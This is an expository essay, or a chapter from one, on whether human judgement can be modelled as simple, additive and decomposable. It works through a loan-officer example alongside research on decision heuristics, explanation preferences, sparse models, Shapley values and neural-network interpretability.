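Every combination appears once, so the weight of a cue is the average rating of the applicants who have it minus the average rating of those who don't. For income this is 6.25 − 4.25 = 2. For a clean payment record it is 7.75 − 2.75 = 5, and for time in the job it is 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. The fitted model is

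rating = 1.5 + 2 × income + 5 × record + 0.5 × job

where each cue counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its predictions are never more than half a point from the officer's ratings. If the researchers drop the job and raise the constant to 1.75, the largest error is still only three quarters of a point, so two cues are nearly as good as three.

A real study needs many more cases, because people don't always judge the same case the same way. Researchers often include some cases twice to measure this inconsistency, and keep others back to test the model on judgements it was not fitted to.

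The weights also depend on which cases the researchers choose. If every applicant had spent between two and three years in her job, time in the job would seem not to matter, even if the officer would refuse anyone hired last week. In real files, the cues are also correlated. People with high incomes may miss fewer payments, which makes it hard to tell which of the two influenced the officer. Invented files avoid this problem, but they may describe people an officer would never meet.

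### Deciding by one cue

A weighted sum lets a strong point make up for a weak one. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996 that people often use a simpler method, which they called take-the-best. A person choosing between two options checks the most useful cue first. If it favours one option, she chooses that option and ignores the rest of the cues. If it doesn't, she goes on to the next cue, and she guesses if no cue separates the two. In a test on the populations of German cities, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that take-the-best was about as accurate as multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues.

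Suppose the bank can make one more loan and has two applicants. Anna earns 80,000, has missed one payment and has spent five years in her job. Beth earns 40,000, has never missed a payment and has spent two years in hers. The bank's rule gives Anna 16 − 3 + 5 = 18 points and Beth 8 − 0 + 2 = 10, so Anna would get the loan. An officer who uses take-the-best and starts with missed payments would lend to Beth without looking at their incomes.

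Most loan decisions are about one applicant at a time. For these, psychologists have a similar method called the matching heuristic, which has a default answer, such as approval. The decision-maker checks up to *k* cues in order and refuses as soon as one of them gives a warning. Researchers find the order and the value of *k* from past decisions. Suppose an officer has refused 40 of 100 applicants:

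| | Applicants | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, new job | 10 | 8 |
| Missed payment, long in job | 20 | 19 |
| No missed payment, new job | 10 | 4 |
| No missed payment, long in job | 60 | 9 |

The officer refused 27 of the 30 people with a missed payment (90%) and 12 of the 20 with a new job (60%), so missed payments rank first. With *k* = 1, the heuristic predicts refusal for everyone with a missed payment and approval for everyone else, which matches 27 + 57 = 84 of her decisions. With *k* = 2, it also predicts refusal for the ten people with a new job and no missed payments. She approved six of those and refused four, so the matches fall to 82. The researchers therefore choose one cue, although her decisions also varied somewhat with whether the person had a new job.

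Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, tested this heuristic on English magistrates, who decide whether a defendant waits for the next hearing at liberty, at liberty under conditions, or in custody. The heuristic described and predicted their decisions better than two models that add up all the cues. The heuristic implies that magistrates looked at little of the available information and based their decisions on one cue. Some relied on cues named in bail law and others on "extra-legal" cues, which they did not report as influential. All were highly confident in their decisions.

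In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Dhami reported on bail decisions in two courts. The heuristic again predicted decisions better than a weighted sum of the cues, which was meant to represent due process. In one court, the heuristic predicted a punitive decision if the prosecution, a previous bench or the police had already asked for or imposed conditions or custody, and a non-punitive one otherwise. Dhami said the courts were "passing the buck".

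Dhami found that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. This weakens the argument that the police, the prosecution and the bench were all responding to the same facts and would have agreed even if each had considered the case independently. But the police or the prosecution may have known something that she had no record of.

Burglars seem to have described their cues better than the magistrates did. Snook, Dhami and Kavanagh (2011), in *Simply criminal*, showed 40 burglars photographs of 20 homes and asked whether anyone was in. The matching heuristic predicted their answers better than a weighted sum did, and its cues also corresponded better to the ones the burglars rated as important. The most important cue was whether a vehicle was outside. A burglar has no reason to hide that he looks for a car, but a magistrate may not want to admit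 relying on something the law doesn't mention, so the difference may reflect candour more than self-knowledge.

### Does the person use the simple rule?

A simple rule can fit a set of decisions even if nobody used it to make them. Suppose all the bank's applicants earned 40,000 and had spent one or two years in their jobs. Anyone with no more than one missed payment would score at least 8 − 3 + 1 = 6, and anyone with two would score at most 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. A researcher could then predict every decision from missed payments alone and might conclude that the bank ignores income, even though its formula always gives points for income.

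The psychologist Arndt Bröder pointed out a more technical weakness in Dhami's comparison. The matching heuristic could use whatever number of cues fitted best, while the weighted sum had to use them all. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges’ decisions*, removed the heuristic's advantage when they analysed 639 case files from two traffic judges in Israel. They fitted the models to a random half of the files, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 50 times.

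The weighted sum now did slightly better than the heuristic, but the difference was not statistically significant. The versions of the heuristic used far fewer cues, between 1.18 and 3.32 on average, while the weighted sum used between 6.14 and 8.90, even when it could leave some out. Leiser and Schatzberg thought it remarkable that the heuristic could do nearly as well with so few cues.

However, neither model predicted the sentences well. The heuristic was right only about 60% of the time, and guessing would have been right half the time, because Leiser and Schatzberg had divided the sentences into a harsher half and a more lenient half. The judges may have relied on things the researchers left out, such as the defence's arguments and the defendant's finances. With so much unexplained, a tie between the models is weak evidence that the judges used only one or two cues. The researchers wanted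 to compare the models with the judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they decided.

There are still reasons to expect simple rules in such a court. The judges had a few minutes for each case, about twenty facts to consider, and no feedback that could have taught them a better rule. A loan officer may be in a different position. Leiser and Schatzberg cite a review which suggests that the main effort in using many cues is finding the information, and that combining it takes less effort than psychologists had assumed. An officer who has the whole file therefore has less reason to stop at the first cue than someone who must telephone an employer to learn the second.

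The best way to tell the methods apart is to use cases where they give different answers, such as the choice between Anna and Beth. Morris and colleagues did this in their rented-home studies, and about half the participants relied on a single attribute. So some people do decide this simply, at least when choosing between homes described in a table. But when researchers show only that one cue predicts decisions well in ordinary files, this describes the pattern of decisions and leaves open how people reached them.

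### How simple do people like explanations to be?

People can give more or fewer reasons for a decision than the number of cues they used to make it. How many they give depends partly on what their audience finds convincing, and psychologists have found evidence that people prefer fewer reasons as well as evidence that they prefer more.

In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo asked people to explain the symptoms of imaginary aliens. An alien's two symptoms could come from a single disease or from two diseases that each caused one symptom. When people had no other information, they preferred the single disease.

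Two causes can be more probable than one if they are common enough. If one alien in 50 has the single disease, and one in five has each of the others independently, the probability of having both of the others is 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25, twice that of the single disease. Lombrozo told people how common the diseases were and found that they needed disproportionate evidence before they switched to the two-disease explanation. They did not switch when it was only somewhat more probable, but did when the evidence was unambiguous. Some people who chose a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its cause had been.

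Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes in an explanation. Michael Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, compared this with the number of causes it leaves unexplained. Suppose a borrower lost her job, which made her fall behind with her rent, which made her miss a loan payment. This explanation has two causes of the missed payment, but only the job loss is unexplained. If instead she had an unexpected medical bill and also forgot the date, both causes are unexplained. People preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, and they didn't mind a long explanation if everything in it followed from one unexplained cause.

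In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, however, Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues (2017) found that people preferred more complex explanations, which gave more causal mechanisms for the same effect. They asked people to rate how good real explanations from the internet were, many of them from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, and simplicity did not predict the ratings. Zemla and colleagues suggested that people want enough causes to make the effect seem inevitable.

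Pacer and Lombrozo's distinction resolves some of the conflict, because an online explanation that goes through five steps from one starting point is complex by Zemla's measure and simple by theirs. But the distinction can't explain a preference for additional, separate causes. A difference in what people are unsure about reconciles the findings better. In the alien experiments, people had to work out which diseases were present, and each disease was enough to produce its symptoms. People reading about why something happened often already accept that the causes were present, and want to know whether those causes are enough to explain it.

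A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that 10% of the bank's customers lose a job in a given year and 20% have a large medical bill, independently. Of those with only the job loss, 60% miss a payment, and of those with both, 80% do. When the bank knows nothing except that a customer missed a payment, it can compare two explanations by multiplying how common the causes are by how often they lead to a missed payment:

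- job loss only: (0.1 × 0.8) × 0.6 = 0.048
- both: (0.1 × 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.016

The simpler explanation is three times as likely. But if the bank already knows that the customer lost her job and had the bill, only the last number in each line matters, and mentioning both makes the missed payment less surprising (80% against 60%). In 2019, Samuel Johnson, J. J. Valenti and Frank Keil similarly proposed that people use simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits what happened.

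A loan officer explaining a refusal usually has the file open, so the facts in it are not in doubt, and she may sound more convincing if she lists several of them. When she guesses why a borrower defaulted, she may favour a single cause too strongly. Pacer and Lombrozo found that choosing a simpler but less likely explanation also distorts people's memory of what they had seen. An officer who blames most defaults on careless spending could come to remember more careless spenders than she met, and then let that false memory influence how she judges the next applicant. We can't infer how many cues she used from the number of reasons she gives in either situation.

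### How engineers make a model sparse

Engineers can control how many factors a model uses. In a linear model, the usual measure of sparsity is the number of inputs whose weights are not zero, and the computer can minimise

error + λ × (number of non-zero weights)

where λ is the reduction in error that an input must achieve to earn its place. The earlier model that predicted a borrower's later missed payments from her previous ones had an error of 62 with a weight of zero, and about 2 with the best weight, 2.07. The input reduces the error by about 60, so the computer keeps it if λ is below 60 and drops it if λ is higher.

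Unfortunately, with 20 possible inputs there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations to consider, and each further input doubles the number. A popular shortcut is the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996 and which penalises the size of the weights. For the same borrowers, the computer minimises

14w² − 58w + 62 + λ|w|

and the best weight is (58 − λ)/28 as long as λ is below 58. It is 2 when λ = 2, and 1 when λ = 30. From λ = 58 upwards it is exactly zero, and the input drops out. The curve always has one lowest point, so the search is quick, but the penalty also shrinks the weights that remain. With λ = 30 the model would predict only about half as many later missed payments as the best-fitting one.

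Other kinds of model need other measures of simplicity. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied sets of if-then rules. An engineer can limit the number of rules, the length of each rule, or how often the same terms recur. Each limit may reduce accuracy, so they wanted to know which ones help readers.

### What makes a set of rules hard to use

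Lage and colleagues invented rules about which foods or medicines suit various aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. People used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept 367, after excluding those who failed the practice questions or were otherwise unsuitable.

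New concepts slowed people down most. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same research, gives the example of a rule that defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then refers to windy aliens. Each additional concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, compared with about 1 second for each additional line. Going from one concept to five added roughly 20 seconds, and going from two lines to ten added roughly 10. The effect of extra lines was statistically significant for only one of the two topics, food and medicine. Repeating terms made no significant difference to speed.

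People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the definition each time instead of introducing a name for it. The researchers had expected names to save time, because a reader can remember "windy" more easily than its definition. The result may not hold for familiar concepts. "Windy" is a strange name for coughing, but a banker wouldn't need to look up "short of money". Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiarity, or using a concept more often, would change this.

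None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and think this made any difficulty show up as longer answer times. But people made more mistakes, and took 9 to 21 seconds longer, when asked about the effect of changing a fact than when asked to predict a recommendation. This matters because a refused loan applicant often wants to know what would have happened if one thing had been different.

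Some earlier studies that Lage and colleagues cite even found that people could understand larger models better. In one, Todd Kulesza and colleagues found that complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people understand accurately how it worked. In another, on software that advises doctors, overly detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the software too much, while short ones reduced both trust and reliance. So a more complex explanation can be more convincing, as it was on Reddit, even when the model's advice is no better.

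### Do sparse models help people catch mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this on 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and the two models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so the researchers could compare the effects of presentation alone.

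In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. This is good evidence that sparsity makes a transparent model easier to simulate. But these participants followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better, on average, if they had accepted the predictions unchanged.

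The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models priced it far too high because they added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1.05 million for all three. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though they could have worked out the cause from the $350,000 weight. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave the same results.

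Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the model's details to notice that the apartment was unusual. Two further experiments support this. When people estimated the prices before seeing any model, those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers pointed out that an apartment had an unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing ordinary apartments. So sparsity probably helps people who can see inside a model, mainly by sparing them the extra detail.

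The participants were ordinary people working online, and a surveyor would be unlikely to miss three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. But *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also found little benefit from brevity on another task. People judged which of two models was more accurate using explanations that listed the most important inputs, and the study found no evidence that the number of inputs listed affected how well they did. Being able to repeat a model's arithmetic evidently doesn't mean that someone can tell when the model is wrong.

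This suggests that a shorter scorecard will help a bank officer explain a score to an applicant, but won't by itself help her notice that the score is absurd. She would probably do better to read the file and write down anything unusual before looking at the score.

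## Can a human judgement be divided into parts that make sense on their own?

An officer can go through a scorecard with an applicant line by line, because every line means something by itself. Lipton calls this property decomposability and denies that people have it, but he doesn't say which parts of a person he means. The parts could be neurons, the factors in a judgement or the reasons in an explanation.

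### Sums and exceptions

An additive model has the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each function on the right depends on only one input. The bank's loan rule is additive. A missed payment takes away three points whoever the applicant is, so the officer can say what it costs without looking at the rest of the form.

Now suppose that an officer disregards missed payments when the applicant has documented an illness. If s is 1 for people with a doctor's letter and 0 for everyone else, her rule is

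score = 2 × income − 3 × missed + 3 × (missed × s) + years in job

The new term is an interaction, because the effect of one input depends on the value of another. An applicant who earns 40,000, has missed two payments and has been in her job for two years scores 4 without a letter, and the officer refuses her. With a letter she scores 8 − 6 + 6 + 2 = 10 and gets the loan. The letter adds six points to her score, but it would add three for someone with one missed payment and nothing for someone with none.

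The rule "Missed payments count against you unless you were ill" is hardly more difficult to understand than the old one, and Lipton's definition seems to allow it. Lipton gives the example of a decision tree in which every node has a plain description, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In a tree, the effect of one answer usually depends on the answers before it. So a judgement can have meaningful parts without being a sum, but when factors interact, there may be no single way to divide the result among them.

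### Dividing up the credit

Suppose a bank lends only to people who have both a steady income and a clean payment record, and a woman with both gets a loan. Each factor seems to deserve all the credit, because the bank would have refused her without it, but also none, because it would not have been enough on its own.

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a formula for sharing the gains of cooperation, which the popular SHAP method applies to a model's inputs. SHAP adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Here, approval requires both income and a clean record, so the factor added first changes nothing and the one added second brings the approval. Each factor comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so each gets (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2.

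Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Two of them are that the shares must add up to the whole and that interchangeable factors must get equal shares. Here those two conditions are enough to give each factor one half, so we learn nothing new about the loan from the calculation.

The results can also be misleading. The applicant with two missed payments and a doctor's letter scored 10, the same as someone with neither. If we add the missed payments first, the score falls by six points, and adding the letter restores them. If we add the letter first, neither changes the score. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of −3 for the missed payments and +3 for the letter. The officer would say she ignored the missed payments, which describes her rule better than a value of −3 does.

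Biologists had the same problem with nature and nurture. Richard Lewontin pointed out in 1974 that if two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution to the wall by counting his bricks, but this makes no sense if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. The philosopher Elliott Sober developed the argument in his 1988 article "Apportioning Causal Responsibility", which distinguishes how much a cause contributed to one outcome from how much difference it makes across many outcomes. When gravity and an electric force both pull on a particle, physicists can say how much each contributes, because each force has the same effect whether or not the other is present. But a maize plant doesn't grow at all without soil, so nobody can say how many centimetres of its height came from its genes. An experimenter can still grow many plants and work out how much of the variation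 in height is associated with differences in the seed, but that figure will depend on how much the soil varied.

Even under the additive loan rule, how much each factor contributed to the decision depends on the comparison being made, as when the refused applicant compared herself with her neighbour, her sister and her colleague.

### Experts who say they weigh factors in combination

Experts often claim that they can't interpret one sign without looking at the others. Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer tested this in 1968 on radiologists, who judged from X-ray signs whether stomach ulcers were malignant. According to Slovic's *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968), the radiologists interpreted signs in combination in many instances, but this had only a slight influence overall. A weighted sum of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses. Slovic and Lichtenstein's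 1971 review put the additive share at roughly 90%, excluding the radiologists' inconsistency.

Slovic then studied two stockbrokers. Broker A chose 11 factors that he would want to know before recommending a share, such as its dividend yield and the trend in the company's profit margin. Slovic gave each factor two levels, such as high or low, and used 128 of the 2,048 possible combinations to describe imaginary companies. The brokers rated each company at home, from 1 (strongly recommend not buying) to 9 (strongly recommend buying).

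| | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to single factors | 72% | 80% |
| Variance due to interactions | 7% | 5% |
| Interactions as a share of all effects, by size | 27% | 19% |

The last two rows describe the same interactions but differ because variance depends on the squares of the effects. If one factor moves the rating by 4 points and an interaction moves it by 1, the interaction makes up 1/5 of the total effect, or 20%, but only 1/17 of the squares, or 6%. Slovic thought the size of the effects was probably more meaningful psychologically. He also tried counting the separate effects of any two interacting factors as part of their interaction, which raised the figures to 36% and 85%. This seems too generous to interactions, since a factor may affect the rating mostly on its own and still take part in one small interaction. But it shows how much a statement like "experts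 mostly add" depends on the chosen measure.

Slovic preferred effect size partly because it agreed better with the importance the brokers said they had given each factor. The agreement was extremely close for Broker A. This argument assumes that experts know their own weights, so using the close agreement as evidence that they do would be circular.

Broker A could also explain his interactions. He treated a high dividend as a good sign when profit margins were falling and as a bad sign when they were rising. He said that a large dividend compensates for poor earnings, but that good growing companies don't usually pay one, so a company that does may be investing too little in growth. The explanation is sensible, but he gave it after Slovic had shown him a graph of the pattern and asked him to account for it. People in the choice-blindness experiment also gave sensible reasons for a choice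 they hadn't made.

At least some of the interactions are probably real. Testing 55 pairs of factors at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three by chance. But two of the interactions appeared in both brokers' ratings in almost identical form, although the ratings otherwise agreed rather poorly (a correlation of 0.32).

### Why sums fit so well

Clinical psychologists also believed that they judged patterns. Paul Meehl asked 29 of them to judge, from a profile of scores on a personality test, how psychotic each of 861 patients was. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted a weighted sum of 11 scores to each psychologist's judgements. On average, these models agreed with the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists they imitated (a correlation of 0.31 against 0.28). Each model applied the same weights to every patient, whereas tiredness or distraction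 can affect a psychologist's judgement.

Goldberg then averaged the judgements of all 29 psychologists, which removed much of the inconsistency. The average did slightly better than its own model (0.35 against 0.33), which may mean that the sum had left out something useful. Goldberg wrote that researchers had used such models, "probably somewhat inappropriately", to explain how clinicians combine information. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where it describes crystals with the same chemical composition but different structures. A model can similarly match a person's judgements without working as the person does.

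Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan explained in 1974 why additive models do so well. Most factors affect the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others, and errors in measurements and judgements hide small departures from an additive relationship.

Suppose an officer grades income and payment record from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two grades. She never adds anything. Over all 25 combinations, the best additive approximation is

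3 × income grade + 3 × record grade − 9

and the part it misses is (income grade − 3) × (record grade − 3). The additive part has a variance of 36 and the missing part a variance of 4, so the sum accounts for 36/40, or 90%, of the variation. The officer would look about as additive as the radiologists. Even the bank that lends only to people with both a steady income and a clean record would look two-thirds additive, if half the applicants had each quality independently of the other.

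The multiplying officer's judgement becomes additive if a researcher takes logarithms, because log(ab) = log a + log b. So some interactions depend on the researcher's scale. The interaction in Broker A's view of dividends doesn't, because stretching the rating scale cannot turn a good sign into a bad one.

The exact weights may not matter much either. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reviews cases in which models with random weights predicted outcomes better than human judges did, and even better than models fitted to the judges, as long as the weights had the right sign. Equal weights also predicted better than clinical intuition in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. If such different weights all predict well, we can't conclude from a model's good predictions that a person used its weights, or that she added up factors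 at all.

A factor with no weight of its own can still be useful. In an invented case from *The utilization of configural indicators in decision making*, one cue is right 70% of the time and another is useless on its own. But the second cue shows when the first is right 90% of the time and when it is right only 50% of the time. Someone who uses both cues is still right only 70% of the time (half of 90% plus half of 50%), but she knows which choices to check. An additive model would give the second cue a weight of zero.

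Researchers may also have looked for the wrong kind of interaction. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed the judgements Meehl had collected and argued that earlier attempts had failed because they lacked good nonlinear models. Models that included the scatter of the scores within each profile fitted the judgements better than a sum did. Suppose two patients have the same total, but one has moderately raised scores throughout and the other has a single alarming score. A clinician might judge them very differently, but a sum with equal weights can't tell them apart. *Theory and configurality in clinical judgments of expert and novice psychologists* (1997) found that experts gave more weight than novices did to the more pathological information, and attributed this to the experts' professional training.

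The experts were therefore partly right about themselves. They did combine factors, but in many ordinary cases a sum gives nearly the same answers.

### Parts of the mechanism

A good additive fit doesn't show that the brain has a separate part for each factor. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, which means that the elements within each part interact strongly, while the parts interact only weakly with each other. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, where heat spreads quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. For a short time, you can predict the temperature of one room while ignoring the others.

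Brains seem to divide into meaningful parts on a large scale. Damage to certain areas can leave someone unable to recognise faces but still able to read and recognise most objects. However, nobody has found a separate region for a factor as specific as a borrower's missed payments, and single cells often lack a simple meaning. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues reported on monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. Many cells in the front of the brain responded to mixtures of variables, such as a particular picture in a particular position during one version of the task.

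Such mixtures can make later steps simpler. Suppose a cell is active only to the extent that an applicant missed payments without being ill, so that its activity is u = missed × (1 − s). The officer's rule with the illness exception is then

score = 2 × income − 3u + years in job

This is additive again, but one of its parts combines two of the original inputs. Whether a mechanism looks decomposable therefore depends partly on which variables the investigator starts with.

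Other cells appear to stand for one thing. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described a cell in an epilepsy patient that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost none of the other pictures they tried. But they could only test a limited number of pictures, so the cell may have responded to other things as well. Lipton is probably right about most individual neurons. The factors in a judgement can still be meaningful, just as a room can have a temperature even though its individual molecules do not.

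### Reasons given one at a time

People usually present their reasons as a list, even when the factors interact. A doctor describes the features she sees and then writes "so I conclude", as if she had judged each feature separately before reaching a diagnosis. But an overall impression can change how someone sees the features, as it did for the students who found a cold teacher's accent irritating. The list then leaves out how the conclusion affected the way the person saw the evidence.

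People can also describe interactions, either at length, as the stockbroker did, or in a short phrase such as "unless you were ill". But separate statements are easier to follow, and Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, used people's habit of explaining things this way as a guide for machine explanations. They wanted explanations to show why a model chose one answer over another, rule out every alternative, and consist of a few simple components in units that people understand.

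Their method relies on a quantity called the weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good popularised. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

weight of evidence = log [P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false)]

and it shows how far the evidence should move the odds:

log odds after = log odds before + weight of evidence

If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, the fever has a weight of log 2 and doubles the odds of flu. The formula has a separate term for how common flu is, which people tend to neglect.

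Here are some invented figures for 1,000 past borrowers:

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 200 | 800 |
| Missed payment before the loan | 120 | 160 |
| New job | 100 | 200 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

Before the bank knows anything about an applicant, the odds of default are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. For an applicant with both a missed payment and a new job, the odds are 80 to 80, or 1 to 1. Together the two facts multiply the odds by four, so their joint weight is log 4, or 1.39 in natural logarithms.

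How this total is divided between the two facts depends on which is counted first. If the missed payment comes first, its weight is log 3, or 1.10, because it is three times as common among defaulters (60% against 20%). That leaves 0.29 for the new job. If the new job comes first, its weight is log 2, or 0.69, because it is twice as common among defaulters (50% against 25%). That leaves 0.69 for the missed payment. The missed payment therefore provides almost four fifths of the evidence in the first explanation and half in the second, though both use the same table and reach the same total. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the order can affect the values. They suggest basing the order on what is known about how the inputs depend on each other, choosing it at random, or sorting by weight.

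A common shortcut treats the facts as independent within each group. The bank would then multiply the odds by 3 × 2 = 6 and estimate a 60% risk of default, but only 50% of such borrowers defaulted. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues allow this shortcut when the exact probabilities are too hard to estimate. To explain a black box, their method also has to fit a second model to the black box's predictions, so an explanation may be faithful only to the second model. They tested their estimates of the weights on a model that did treat its inputs as independent, and they note that this test couldn't reveal errors from the shortcut.

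When there are many possible answers, the method rules them out in stages. It might first explain why a patient's disease is viral rather than bacterial, and then why it is flu rather than another virus. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tried the method with ten machine-learning practitioners. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the practitioners answered questions about a model that used 59 facts about each news article to sort it into one of six categories.

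Seven of the ten participants struggled with the probabilities that apply before any evidence, and most ignored them or used them wrongly in the tutorial. But they could still answer main-task questions that depended on those probabilities. Seven answered accurately when they used the staged explanations, which one participant called a "story of how the prediction was made". Two gave wrong answers because they confused evidence against a category with a negative input value. The study shows that practitioners can use such explanations, but with ten people and no comparison method, it can't show whether they work better than others. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume machine explanations should resemble human ones.

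### Models built as sums

An engineer can avoid dividing up a complicated decision by building the model as a sum from the start. In a generalised additive model, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, each input has its own curve:

log odds of repaying = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years in job)

The curves can bend, so a first missed payment might count only slightly against a borrower and a second heavily. People can inspect each curve separately, which is how researchers noticed that a pneumonia model counted asthma as a good sign. Later versions add a few interactions between pairs of inputs and show each as a coloured grid. But seeing the parts doesn't guarantee understanding. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists found such models useful but struggled to explain the concepts behind them.

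Lipton's warning about flu and vaccination applies to these models as well. Suppose 2,000 people have the following record:

| | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Not vaccinated | Caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

In both age groups, vaccinated people have half the flu risk of unvaccinated people. But a model without data on age will give vaccination a weight that raises the predicted risk, because old people are more likely to get both the vaccine and the flu.

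The same thing can happen when researchers fit a model to a person. Suppose the loan officer takes away three points per missed payment, but none if the applicant has a doctor's letter. If a third of the applicants with missed payments have a letter and the researcher doesn't record this, the researcher will estimate an average of about −2 points per missed payment, which looks sensible but isn't a weight the officer applies to anyone.

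### Looking for parts inside neural networks

The inputs to a large neural network may be words or pixels, and a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic suggested in 2022 that one cause is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping sets of neurons to store more features than it has neurons.

For example, two neurons can store three features, such as a missed payment, an illness and a new job, as arrows at equal angles: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is present, the activity of both neurons together identifies it, although neither neuron has a meaning of its own. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out, so this method works best when few features are present at once.

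A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this. It learns a long list of candidate features and describes each internal state of the network as a sum of a few of them, and is usually trained with a penalty much like the lasso's. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used this method on their language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strongly amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. This is better evidence than a pattern of activity alone, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the model's behaviour change.

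By the end of 2025 the results were mixed. Anthropic researchers had traced how a model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that it used a feature for Texas to reach "Austin". But they said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and made research on the autoencoders a lower priority.

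In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found a more basic problem. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of the same language model with the same data, changing only the random starting values. In one large example, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Features that appear in only one run may still describe something real, just as weights of 1.10 and 0.69 for the missed payment both describe the same table of borrowers, but they can't be the only way to divide the model into parts.

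In late 2025, OpenAI researchers took a different approach and trained small language models in which most of the connection weights were zero. They could then isolate short, understandable circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Such models need far more computation to train than ordinary ones of the same ability. Engineers who want meaningful parts still do better to build them into a model than to look for them afterwards, but they cannot redesign a human loan officer's judgement in this way.

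## Does more of a favourable factor always count in favour?

An engineer who builds a model as a sum can also fix the direction in which each part affects the score, so that more income never lowers an applicant's score. Nobody can constrain a loan officer's judgment this way, and Lipton listed monotonicity among the properties people lack.

Monotonicity concerns changes to one input while the others stay fixed. It has to hold whatever values the others have, so one pair of cases can refute it, but agreeing pairs can prove it only if they cover every possible case. Some famous experiments changed several inputs at once, which makes them harder to interpret than they look.

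### When more should count against

Suppose people applying for a small loan state their own income and the bank doesn't check it. The officer thinks that someone who claims 50,000 is probably honest (95%), but that someone who claims 400,000 probably isn't (5%), because few people that rich want a small loan. If everyone who lies really earns 20,000, her best estimates of the two incomes are

- claims 50,000: 0.95 × 50,000 + 0.05 × 20,000 = 48,500
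- claims 400,000: 0.05 × 400,000 + 0.95 × 20,000 = 39,000

The officer gives the higher claim the lower estimate, and her judgement is right if her probabilities are. She still prefers people who earn more, so her judgement is monotonic in applicants' actual income but not in the income they claim. This difference disappears if applicants bring payslips.

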